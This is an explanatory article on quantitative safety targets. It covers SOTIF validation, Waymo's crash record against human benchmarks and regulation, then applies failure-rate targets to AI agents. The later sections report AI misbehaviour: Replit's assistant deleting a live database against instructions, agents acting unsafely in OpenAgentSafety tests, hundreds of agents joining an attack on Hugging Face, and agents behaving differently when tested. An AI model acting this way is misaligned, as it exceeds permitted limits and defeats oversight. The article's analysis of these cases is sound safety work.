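Aviation regulators are still reviewing their first learned components, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, has run driverless taxis for the public since 2020. These cars depend on learned components to perceive the road. Because they are already in service, researchers can measure crashes per mile for the whole vehicle and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

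### Hazards when nothing is broken

A camera system may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing even when every part works as designed. Such hazards are covered by ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), rather than ISO 26262. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as dark clothing or low sun, that could make a working system behave dangerously. They improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, use tests to assess the remaining risk, and monitor the cars after release.

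*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) defines the two terms the standard uses for the numbers involved. The acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and the validation target is a value used to argue that the system meets the criterion.

Suppose that the acceptance criterion allows missed pedestrians to cause one injury per 10 million miles. Most misses do no harm, because the pedestrian is not in the car's path or steps back. If one miss in 20 leads to an injury, the car may miss a pedestrian at most once in

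10,000,000 ÷ 20 = 500,000 miles.

The validation target is 1.5 million miles without a miss, which by the 3/λ rule would show with 95% confidence that the car misses less than once per 500,000 miles. Testing for injuries directly would take 30 million miles without an injury. The shorter test relies on the estimate that one miss in 20 causes an injury. If the true figure is one in 10, the target should have been 3 million miles, and a car that passed at 1.5 million may not meet the injury criterion.

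A validation target also depends on the test method, since track tests are measured in trials and road tests in miles. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) adds that earlier work on these targets has not examined whether a component that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another. If the test cars drove mostly in sunshine, the 1.5 million miles would provide little evidence about how they perform in rain.

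### Choosing the criterion

ISO 21448 leaves the choice of criterion to the developer. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard permits qualitative criteria but heavily promotes quantitative ones, and lists its examples:

- GAMAB, from the French for "at least as good overall", compares a new system with the one it replaces.
- A positive risk balance requires the new system to reduce harm overall.
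- ALARP is the British duty to keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate.
- Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, and lets a new technology add only a small fraction to it.

For a driverless car, the first two usually mean doing no worse than human drivers. A regulator could also require a set fraction of the human rate, such as half, which would leave a margin for errors in measuring that rate.

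The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog (2026) calls it a "way too low" bar. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a stricter principle, under which the remaining risk should be no greater than that of a competent human driver. That principle is hard to express as a rate because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo therefore applies the idea one situation at a time. It compares how well its car avoids a collision with how well a modelled driver does, assuming that driver is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict.

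### From deaths per mile to deaths per hour

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Its figure for the first quarter of 2026 is lower, at 0.99, but first quarters tend to be lower than the rest of the year. A separate estimate for the first half of 2026, in NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), is 1.12. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the 2025 rate is

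1.10 × 10⁻⁸ per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is 330 times aviation's 10⁻⁹, or 660 times if the average speed is 60. But the aviation figure applies to a single failure condition, while the road figure counts deaths from all causes. Aviation's original limit for all of an airliner's systems together was 10⁻⁷ per hour, and even that excludes pilot error.

If American traffic had 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, at an average speed of 30 miles an hour, about 110 people would die each year. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 died in 2025. None of the common ways of choosing a safety criterion for driverless cars would require a death rate close to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

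### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%. The required distance without a death is

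−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

Success would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing an improvement takes much longer, because the two rates are close together and deaths are rare. Suppose that the cars are really 20% safer. If humans would cause N deaths over the test distance, the cars would cause 0.8N on average, with random variation of about √(0.8N). To have an 80% chance of showing the improvement with 95% confidence, the difference of 0.2N has to be about 2.5 times the variation:

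0.2N = 2.5 × √(0.8N), so N ≈ 125.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 125 deaths correspond to more than 11 billion miles, about 40 times the distance for the first test. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, the test needs far fewer miles, because a large difference is easier to detect.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Engineers on a safety mailing list discussed another of their figures, 8.8 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars about 400 years to drive. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need 14 years. A fleet that size could provide evidence once in service, but that doesn't help a company decide whether to put the first 100,000 cars on the road. Another contributor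 objected that developers of such a car always have reasons to believe it safe, so the better question is how much the driving adds to that prior confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference takes this approach, which needs evidence for the prior.

### The record of the largest fleet

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash counts next to a human benchmark, the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The 95% intervals in this table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, taking the human benchmark as exact.

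| Crashes | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, with another vehicle at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
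| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The benchmark comes from police records and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates. It uses the methods of a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found similar reductions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent car models.

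The best independent check is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles. They read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

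Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes the possibility of no difference. The preprint has only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, and its interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many, which is too wide to confirm or contradict Waymo's much larger dataset.

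Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was usually by driving too cautiously, for example by stopping in a bad place.

No comparable rates exist for other companies. They have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not miles driven, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that crash counts cannot be used to compare risk without a measure of exposure.

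### Testing the comparison

Road type should matter a good deal. Waymo excludes freeways from both its own data and the human data because its cars have driven few miles on them, so the results apply only to surface streets. The benchmark also includes no snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. In the preprint, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody knows how much of the human driving took place on such roads, so it is unclear how much of the difference in injuries is due to slower streets.

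The benchmark depends heavily on the area chosen. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the preprint by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and the preprint covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo also raises the human figure to account for injury crashes not reported to the police.

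That last correction assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without it, Waymo's overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. A much harsher test compares Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 with the preprint's benchmark of 1.49 for all cities, which still gives a reduction of 55%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, which reports minor injuries that many people would not, and the two figures cover different years. The exact percentage therefore depends on the method, but the estimates would have to be wrong by much more than these differences for the cars to be as dangerous as human drivers.

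Empty cars also lower the injury count. In the preprint, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Waymo counts only crashes in which its car makes contact. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. A driver trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Because nothing hit the Waymo, the comparison would omit this crash even if it included freeways. Police data also omit human drivers who contribute to a crash without making contact, but if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the comparison will miss part of the harm they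 cause.

Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Waymo drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026. If it released a new version every two months, each would drive about 33 million miles. Human drivers would have about seven crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so a version as bad as human drivers would probably be noticed. But human drivers would have less than one fatal crash, so nobody could judge the fatality rate of a single version.

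Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they share its faults. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June 2026, after several of the cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. If a human driver made this mistake, we would learn little about other drivers, but Waymo recalled thousands of cars because of it.

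Finally, the cars can ask a person for help in unusual situations. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote staff programme consistent with industry practice, and that these staff supply information to the cars. The crash rate therefore describes the cars together with the staff and the network connecting them. It might not hold if the fleet grew faster than the staff, or if thousands of cars asked for help at once.

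### Whether anyone can judge fatal crashes

Waymo's mileage is now almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock's test requires of a fleet with no deaths, which is 272 million miles at the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. But an Arizona news report, *Data* (2026), describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. With one death on its record, the fleet would need 431 million miles.

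The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 cases of a human driver being involved in a fatal crash over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. They count a crash between two cars twice, which is appropriate for comparison with a single fleet. At a rate of 2.2, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026, compared with about three at the national rate of 1.10.

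With six expected, the chance of seeing one or none is below 2%, which would be good evidence of an improvement, but with three expected, it is 20%. The result depends on the benchmark, and one more fatal crash would also change it. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths, and it publishes no separate fatality comparison.

Suppose Waymo's true rate is half the benchmark of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To have about an 80% chance of showing an improvement, it would need to drive about 900 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have been in 20 fatal crashes. That would take roughly three more years at the pace of early 2026. The data would then come from a mixture of old and new software in a growing number of cities.

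### Legal requirements

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

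The United States does not belong to that agreement. A parallel text, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), is meant for worldwide use. It would require tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring after release.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at improving road safety overall. The Act does not set a target crash rate. As of 2025, the government planned to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

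American federal law does not require approval before a company sells a car. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which set no crash rate for automated driving. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. The main federal rule specific to these vehicles is an order that requires companies to report crashes. An amendment in June 2025 raised the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for human drivers, which should make future crash rates easier to compare.

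The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are unusual in suggesting a number, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another method. At 30 miles an hour, it is equivalent to about a third of the current American road death rate. To demonstrate it through driving, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours, or 900 million miles, without a death.

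### Safety cases and the limits of an average

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to produce a safety case for the car in its operational design domain. For example, a claim about pedestrians at night might rest on test results for the detector and on a rule that the car slows down when visibility is poor. UL 4600 lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark or a required number of test miles.

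Developers also have to check the claims after release. If a safety case assumes that the car fails to detect one pedestrian per 500,000 miles, but the fleet's records show one per 200,000, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. The developer then has to correct the car or the argument. These checks can reveal a problem long before the crash rate does.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the work on UL 4600, argues that a better average crash rate is not sufficient for safety, partly because an average can hide a transfer of risk. For example, if replacing human drivers with driverless cars cut a city's deaths among people in vehicles from 80 to 30 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 40, total deaths would fall by 30%. Yet twice as many pedestrians would die, and most of them would never have chosen to ride in a driverless car.

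He also argues that a good average does not excuse negligent driving. Twenty years of safe driving would not lead a court to acquit a driver who ran a red light and killed someone. Likewise, a company that knows its cars enter closed construction sites should fix the problem, whatever the cars' overall record. In practice, a single crash can also outweigh a good average. In 2023, a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues name this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down a company's driverless programme.

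Waymo's figures counter the first argument for its own fleet, at least for injuries, since crashes that hurt pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80%. They don't show that another company's cars would do the same. Supporters of early deployment reply more generally that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a strong argument if the cars are safer at release and continue to improve, but the company has to make the case that they are safer before it has driven enough miles to prove it.

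Teoh and colleagues take a position between the two. They say that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a fleet "safe", but they defend the average driver as a simple benchmark that researchers can calculate quickly. Waymo also relies on its safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and uses the crash record as a later check. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a company may offset new harms against the ones it prevents. Driving more miles cannot settle that, though more detailed crash data can show whether the cars are making anyone less safe.

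## Applying such targets to general-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. A general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as writing software and booking flights, so people have to decide what to count before they can set a failure-rate target for it. With a driverless car, which only drives, researchers can count crashes per mile.

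### What has to be defined first

The unit of exposure could be an action, a task or an hour. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per task, finishes two tasks an hour, and causes one dangerous outcome in 10,000 tasks. Its rate is 10⁻⁴ per task, 10⁻⁶ per action and 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If faster chips double its speed, the hourly rate doubles, although no single task has become more dangerous. A rate per task avoids this problem but requires a definition of where a task begins and ends.

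A target also needs a defined dangerous outcome, operational design domain and input distribution. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that none of these is well defined for current agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will encounter, and the software and data around it keep changing. Khlaaf concluded in 2023 that general models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risk without a defined operating envelope.

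A narrow deployment can supply most of what is missing. Zhao describes a language model that answers customers' questions about disputed bills:

| | Agent with open-ended tools | Billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Tasks range from one search to days of work | One conversation, from a new dispute to an answer, a handover to staff, abandonment or a set limit |
| Serious failure | Depends on the task and the tools | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
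| Operational design domain | Any website, program or document | Billing questions, a restricted account summary and policy documents, with no power to change an account |
| Input distribution | Unknown, and different for each user | The company can estimate it from its records |

Zhao's hypothetical criterion requires 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. If the conversations are independent and representative, a test of 119 with no serious failures would meet it.

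The error rate can vary greatly with the input distribution. Zhao cites tests in which GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks were like the first set and 10% were like the second, the user would see errors in about 13% of tasks. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 41%.

The deployment also affects which failures are dangerous. A chatbot that refuses a request is usually just annoying, but *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of language models that control vehicles, counts refusals and very slow responses as potential hazards. Its 30 samples are enough to show that such failures occur, but too few to estimate how often.

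An agent can still be unreliable when its deployment is well defined. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for three layers of a caregiver robot. If safety requires all three layers to work and they fail independently, the robot's overall probability of success is about 0.79. It would then fail about one time in five, which is twice the highest rate that IEC 61508 allows for a safety function at SIL 1, its lowest level.

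### Measurements of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrive in a different format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
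- Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

One measure of an agent's consistency comes from running each task five times, calculating the share of successes p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 over very many runs, but about 0.23 on average with only five, because a few runs often give the same result by chance. Both agents have an accuracy of 60%, but only the first succeeds on a fixed set of tasks, which a company can learn and assign to it.

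The February 2026 preprint, which *New Paper* summarises, covered 14 models. The current version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, a test of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the original 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

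Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. All the models were inconsistent from run to run, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models remained sensitive to the wording of an instruction.

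Other measures improved. Newer models' average stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

These results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability are different, but they fall far short of demonstrating a failure rate. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs. Even if all the runs were independent and none contained a violation, they would only support an upper limit of about 2.3% on the violation rate. Five attempts at the same task are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

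The safety score can also hide rare but serious harm. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, since averaging would hide the worst cases.

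Another language model judges which runs count as violations. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), this kind of judge sometimes missed unsafe changes, such as a leaked document, that a rule-based check detected. If a judge misses half of all dangerous outcomes, 3,000 runs that it marks as clean support an upper limit on the failure rate of 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³.

Rabanser and colleagues base their dimensions on safety engineering, but they describe some of the standards inaccurately. They correctly say that DO-178C requires extensive testing and planned assurance activities, but wrongly add that it mandates environmental qualification, which means testing equipment against conditions such as heat, vibration and lightning. A separate hardware standard, DO-160, covers this, as they state elsewhere in the paper. They present DO-178C as a more rigorous version of classical reliability concepts, although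 it rejects any inference from a software level to a failure rate. For SIL 4, they give a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, whereas IEC 61508's range is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand. These mistakes do not affect the measurements, but a good score on the twelve metrics does not mean that an agent meets any of these standards.

### How errors add up over a long task

If each step of a task fails with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability

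P(success) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure probability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If a single wrong step fails the task and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. To fail no more than one such task in a thousand, it can get at most about one step in 100,000 wrong.

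The formula overestimates the failure rate if the agent can correct its mistakes. If the agent repairs a share r of them in time, the failure probability per step falls from p to p(1 − r). With p at 1% and r at 90%, the agent completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. To reach one failure in a thousand tasks, it would have to repair 99.9% of its mistakes.

Agents recover most easily when a tool returns an error message and they can try again. Rabanser and colleagues simulated timeouts, server errors and similar faults in 20% of tool calls, and most models lost little accuracy. However, in their published pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees the error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 2% of all calls, would then reach the agent. An agent is also less likely to repair a mistake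 it has not noticed, and some actions are hard to undo. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions prohibited this.

An agent with a given average error rate can also complete more tasks if its errors cluster in a few of them. Suppose that one task in ten is confusing and the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong, while it makes no mistakes in the other nine. The average is still 1% per step, but the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% expected with independent errors. A developer who saw this success rate and assumed that errors were independent would calculate an error rate of about 0.1% per step, ten times too low. The developer could raise the success rate only by improving the agent on the confusing tasks, since it already makes no mistakes in the others.

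Clustered errors are harder to recover from, though. If the agent misunderstands the request at the start, that misunderstanding can affect every later step and any check of its own work.

### Task length and the lowest SIL band

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR also reports an 80% horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

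The estimates depend heavily on METR's choice of tasks and modelling assumptions. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) then lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR also did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

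Both success levels fall short even of SIL 1, with its limit of one failure in ten demands. An agent at its 80% horizon fails on one task in five, and at its 50% horizon on one in two. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute of human working time, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/16):

| Success probability | Upper limit of | Task length |
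|---|---|---|
| 90% | SIL 1 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | SIL 2 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | SIL 3 | 1.4 minutes |

This is an extrapolation, and real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It still shows how far a horizon can shrink when the required success rate rises.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that a SIL limits dangerous failures, while METR counts unfinished or incorrect tasks. If one failed task in a hundred were dangerous, an agent at its 80% horizon would fail dangerously on 2 × 10⁻³ of tasks, which is within the SIL 2 range. A success rate also does not record damage an agent causes while completing a task.

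A more capable agent may even cause harm more often. In *OpenAgentSafety*, 35% to 49% of tasks failed before the agent could do anything unsafe. In the remaining runs, the models behaved unsafely 49% to 73% of the time. If 40% of runs fail early and half of the rest are unsafe, 30% of all runs are unsafe. An agent that never failed early, but was equally likely to act unsafely when it had the chance, would be unsafe in 50% of runs. The tasks were designed to test for unsafe behaviour and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures do not describe ordinary use today.

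### Copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same flaws. Common-cause failures therefore limit how much protection one copy adds by checking another's work, as they do with other identical channels.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that the shared fraction of failures can be large. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test joined one attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If one agent joined, the chance that another agent in the test also joined was about 58%. For industrial equipment, engineers usually assume a common-cause share between 1% and 10%.

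The 58% figure comes from a single event that attracted attention because so many agents took part, and there is no matching count of occasions when just one misbehaved. It is therefore not an estimate of the common-cause share for agents in general. The agents also exchanged messages, so they may have influenced each other as well as sharing a model. But the incident does show that extra copies cannot be treated as independent safeguards.

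Shared failures also change what an average rate means for the public. An average of one harmful action a day among a million agents could mean one every day, or 1,000 at once about every three years. A company might be able to handle one a day but be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once. If the failures came in bursts, the company would probably see none in the first year, so its early operating record could look perfect.

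### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Some researchers want numerical limits for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, and gives examples from aviation and British nuclear regulation. The aviation threshold is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In the nuclear example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. The paper does not propose using such thresholds as the only criterion.

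*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These require extra protection once a model can perform certain tasks, such as those that would help someone build a weapon. A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability of harm, but it leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model and what else might stop them. Ziosi and colleagues point to proposals that would tie these thresholds to quantitative risk tiers and specific accident scenarios.

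Other developers compare a new model's risk with a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. But this baseline can rise over time. If each model may add 10% to the risk of the one before, ten generations could multiply the original risk by 2.6, even though every release passed its test.

An absolute limit avoids this drift but needs an estimate of the risk. For a misuse scenario, an analyst could multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that the model provides decisive help and the chance that the attempt then succeeds. With 200 attempts and chances of 10⁻² and 10⁻³, the result is 2 × 10⁻³ disasters a year, or one in 500 years. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 500,000 years to two a year. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ also came from rough inputs, but aircraft engineers could measure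 how often parts failed and regulators could count accidents. For a new kind of AI disaster, there may be no such record.

The best argument for a safety case without an overall number is that an assessor can check some claims directly even when failure rates can't be estimated. For example, a developer may be unable to estimate how often an agent will try to make an unauthorised payment, but can show that it has no access to the payment system. UL 4600 likewise sets no pass mark. The weakness of this approach is that two assessors may accept very different risks, and neither has to state how much risk remains. A sensible compromise is to require numbers for what testing can measure, such as wrong refunds per thousand conversations, and to state openly which claims rest on judgement.

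### Attackers and deliberate behaviour

A failure rate measured in ordinary use no longer applies when someone attacks the agent, because the attacker chooses the inputs. A sentence that makes an agent reveal private data might occur by accident once in a billion conversations, but someone who finds it can send it as often as they like, to every copy of the model.

Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their metrics, and Zhao treats security and reliability as separate arguments. Researchers can measure how often attacks succeed, but the rate depends on the attacker's effort. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000. A useful claim about resistance to attack would have to state the number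 of attempts and the methods tested, and someone would have to update it whenever attackers found a new method.

The same objection applies if the agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would sample its behaviour under test and not in use. Counting failures during real work would avoid this problem, but the count would include only failures that have already occurred and that people have noticed.

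Limits on what an agent can do are less affected by these problems. If separate software caps every refund at $50, the cap applies whatever an attacker writes and whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Engineers can test that software, or even prove it correct, as they can with a simple runtime monitor. The limits still have to cover the total harm. An attacker who found a way to get one improper refund could repeat it a thousand times, so the company would also need a daily cap on total refunds across all copies of the agent.
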